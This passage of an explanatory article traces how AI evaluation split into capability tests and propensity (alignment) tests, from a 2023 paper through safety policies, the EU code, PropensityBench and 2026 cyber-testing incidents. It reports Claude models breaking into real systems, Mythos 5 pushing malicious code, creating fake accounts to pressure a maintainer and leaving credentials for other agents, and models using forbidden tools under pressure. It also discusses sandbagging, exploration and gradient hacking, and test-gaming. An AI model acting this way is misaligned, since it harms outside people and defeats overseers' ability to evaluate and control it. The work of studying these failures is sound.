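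This matters for outside review of alignment evidence. Version 3.4, still in force at the time, requires Anthropic to get an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past this threshold. The reviewers must have expertise in testing both dangerous capabilities and propensities, and should know how such tests can mislead. But the requirement applies to particular models, so it is unclear whether a decision based on future models triggers it.

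### Propensities in the EU code and other documents

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose risks on a very large scale, it lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of risk. The propensities include seeking power, resisting changes to goals and colluding with other AI systems, which all resemble behaviours that Shevlane and colleagues had listed. The code's list also includes making up facts and discriminatory bias, so the category is again broader than alignment in the 2023 paper.

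Companies that sign the code agree to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances include the tools and access a model has. The "and/or" gives companies some choice, so a company that follows the code might not test propensities for every risk.

Two other documents are less binding. In 2025, an international group of researchers published the Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities. It includes work on assessing both propensities and dangerous capabilities, but places no obligations on developers. Meta's 2026 report on Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code, includes tests of dangerous capabilities and one assessment of propensity.

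### Which links to the 2023 paper are documented?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) has the clearest link to the May 2023 paper, which it cites for a longer discussion of how to use the two kinds of assessment. Seven people co-wrote both papers, and Shevlane gave feedback on the later one. Several of the 2023 paper's authors also worked on DeepMind's 2024 tests, which cover some of the same capabilities, so the tests are a fairly direct continuation of the paper.

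Anthropic gave its policy a different origin, crediting a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. It thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice in 2023 and credited the group again in 2025, when it was called METR. Christiano and Jack Clark of Anthropic had both co-written the May 2023 paper, so people close to the policy knew about the division. But ARC Evals had been planning both kinds of evaluation since 2022, which is enough to explain the policy's resemblance to the paper without any direct influence.

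Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both helped write the 2023 paper, were among the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's chapter on safety and security. Their involvement makes it plausible that the paper had some influence on the code, but it does not show where the code's treatment of propensities came from.

Governments may also have taken up these ideas through company policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Company frameworks can only partly explain the AI Act, since Shevlane and colleagues cited a draft of it four months before Anthropic published its first policy.

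## Has the division held up in later debate and testing?

In July 2023, Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* expanded on his March argument that behavioural tests are better for evaluating capabilities than alignment. It drew much the same distinction as "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had in May, between what a model could do if it tried and when it would try.

Hubinger thought good rules would need both kinds of evaluation. His simplified example resembled ARC's 2022 plan but relied on forecasts. Before training its next model, a developer would have to be confident either that the model could not cause a catastrophe or that it would not try to.

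### Why Hubinger trusted capability tests more

The simplest way to test capabilities or alignment is to give a model tasks and record what it does, but nothing penalises the model for a misleading answer. A model that can detect the test can give any impression. Testers can disguise the test, but Hubinger thought the model would have the advantage, because it could treat everything as a test until it encountered something testers can't fake. Christiano's example was the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it, although a computer could check the answer at once.

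In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. This makes cheating harder because, as Hubinger had argued in March, training should remove any habit of holding back. Testers only have to score the attempts, so they can use this method for tasks they couldn't do themselves. The method can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids ever succeeding. Training then has no success to strengthen, and the testers wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. They can avoid this by first training the model on human examples of success, if people can produce any.

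The method Hubinger trusted most uses only ready-made examples. Testers could collect multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Because this training doesn't use the model's own attempts, the model can't interfere by withholding them. It could still hide its knowledge by interfering with its training in another way, called gradient hacking, but Hubinger thought this so difficult that testers could probably trust the method until models were well beyond human ability. He made an exception for unusual cases, such as a model that can edit its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

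Both training methods show what a model can do after being trained to do it, but not what it does by default. The only behavioural tests left for alignment are therefore the simplest kind, which a deceptive model can most easily fool. Hubinger's proposed alternative was still the one from March, a test of how well developers understand their models.

He did not consider this urgent in 2023, writing that "we don't need good alignment evaluations just yet" because most models could not cause a catastrophe even if they were misaligned. He expected that to change as models improved, and by early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its own capability thresholds.

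### How secure are capability results?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had less confidence in capability tests. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argued that these tests can show that a model is able to do a task but never that it is unable to, so they give only lower bounds on its capabilities. A model that fails might succeed with better prompts, better tools or more training, and testers have no principled way to know when they have tried hard enough.

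In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions. With these, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

This example shows the weakness of testing without fine-tuning, which Hubinger had also criticised, so it doesn't refute him. Barnett and Thiergart separately objected to fine-tuning because people can't write training examples of abilities that no human has, such as finding a type of security flaw nobody knows about. Hubinger had suggested starting from weak human examples and building on them with reinforcement learning, but he thought this would work only if the model couldn't tell which tasks people could demonstrate.

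The missing upper bound on a model's abilities matters less for misuse, because testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing those abilities out. Testers may have an advantage because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but they lose it if somebody steals the model or the developer publishes it. A misaligned model acting on its own is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no tester found.

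Barnett and Thiergart were even more pessimistic about evaluating alignment. They thought honeypots could expose misalignment but not rule it out, and they knew of no method, even in theory, for measuring the propensities that determine how a model acts in new situations.

On this view, a bad result from either kind of evaluation is informative, but a good result is weak evidence. This makes it riskier to use capability results to decide how much alignment evidence a developer needs, as the May 2023 paper's rule of thumb does.

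### Measuring propensity without waiting for capability

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's inclinations before it has the relevant abilities. It gives the model simulated tools that supply those abilities in cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation.

Each of the 979 scenarios gave the model a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. According to the instructions, both tools would complete the task, but the harmful one was forbidden and would have serious consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, with a note that the model was not at fault. The model could keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool.

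If the model avoided the harmful tool, the researchers sent it up to 12 messages with increasing pressure. The senders ranged from automated systems to senior executives. Each scenario had six versions, each with a different kind of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses, a threat to replace the model or a promise of more power. A model's score was the share of runs in which it used the harmful tool at least once.

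The researchers tested 12 models. They also repeated the test with a harmless-sounding name for the harmful tool, while keeping the same description and warnings. These are some of the results:

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
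| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 until the models were put under pressure. When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models said "no" more than 99% of the time. The large gap between their answers and their actions is the kind "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had warned about.

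These percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary work, because the safe tool never worked, a run could last 156 turns, and a single use of the harmful tool was enough for a run to count. Comparing models and conditions is more informative than any one score.

Sehwag and colleagues also found that propensity was largely unrelated to general capability. Their propensity scores had a correlation of about 0.10 with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They described its direction in two opposite ways, but with 12 models, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero. The result supports measuring propensity separately, since a developer can't infer it from a model's general capability. It doesn't show that propensity is unrelated to dangerous capabilities, because LMArena ratings don't measure whether a model can carry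 out a cyberattack.

### A formula for propensities

A more mathematical approach starts from item response theory, which examiners use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a standard version, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how steeply the probability rises. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, pointed out that this doesn't suit propensities, because a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. They gave each question an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and multiplied two curves together:

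P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the model's propensity. The first curve lowers the probability when θ is too low, and the second lowers it when θ is too high. The researchers set A so that the probability is 1 in the middle of the band. They also made the curves steeper for narrow bands by replacing a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the band's width. If there is no upper limit, the second curve drops out and the formula becomes the standard one for capabilities.

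Suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. On the researchers' scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1. If the parameter a is 1, a model at −1 chooses correctly with probability 1. The probability falls to about 0.54 for a model at 1, the top of the band, and to about 0.17 for a more risk-averse model at 2.

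The researchers measured four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They then tested whether knowing a model's propensities helps predict which questions it will get right. Adding propensities to a predictor that already used capabilities slightly improved its score on benchmarks it had not seen, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks it had seen, the improvement was not statistically significant. None of the four propensities is close to seeking power or resisting shutdown.

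In most cases, the models' measured propensities closely followed instructions to be, for example, more or less cautious. A measurement therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and changing them may change the result.

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which contains test questions for 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. They had not yet used the questions to measure any AI system. They preferred the term "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and "less loaded". A tester can report that a model is very competitive without first deciding whether that is good or bad. For extreme risks, though, somebody still has to make that judgement, because a developer needs to know which propensities would lead a capable model to cause a catastrophe.

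### Capability tests that reached real targets

Some cybersecurity tests have unexpectedly produced evidence about alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems while trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

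The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in July. It had given models internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

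When testers ran capability evaluations without the usual safeguards, they had to rely on a secure environment, or on the models' good conduct, to protect outsiders. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had already pointed out this danger in 2023.

The behaviour only partly resembled the behaviour that the 2023 paper proposed testing for. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It did find recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Behaviour in UK AISI's tests came closer to the collusion on the 2023 list. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that left login details and instructions for other agents running the same test.

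### What the models said about their surroundings

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have used the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

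Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model first decided that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then realised its error and stopped. In most reruns, however, it carried on.

UK AISI reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,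 it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

This supports the 2023 paper's warning about relying on what a model says. It also complicates Hubinger's worry that a deceptive model would assume it was in a test and behave well, because Mythos 5 said it was in a test and behaved badly, including when its targets were real. UK AISI acknowledged that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real, in a passage of its first technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted.

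Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model had noted that nothing was real. The incidents give a good reason to do so, since Mythos 5 also claimed that nothing was real when that was false.

Good results are also hard to interpret. In separate tests of whether models would continue an act of sabotage, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. It advised caution because models were increasingly aware of being tested and the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7's clean result did not rule out recklessness in a cybersecurity exercise, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that problem either. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

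In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such an action only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which is some evidence for the first explanation. But both explanations could be partly true, and simulated tests are a poor way to separate them because a model may behave better simply because it recognises the simulation.
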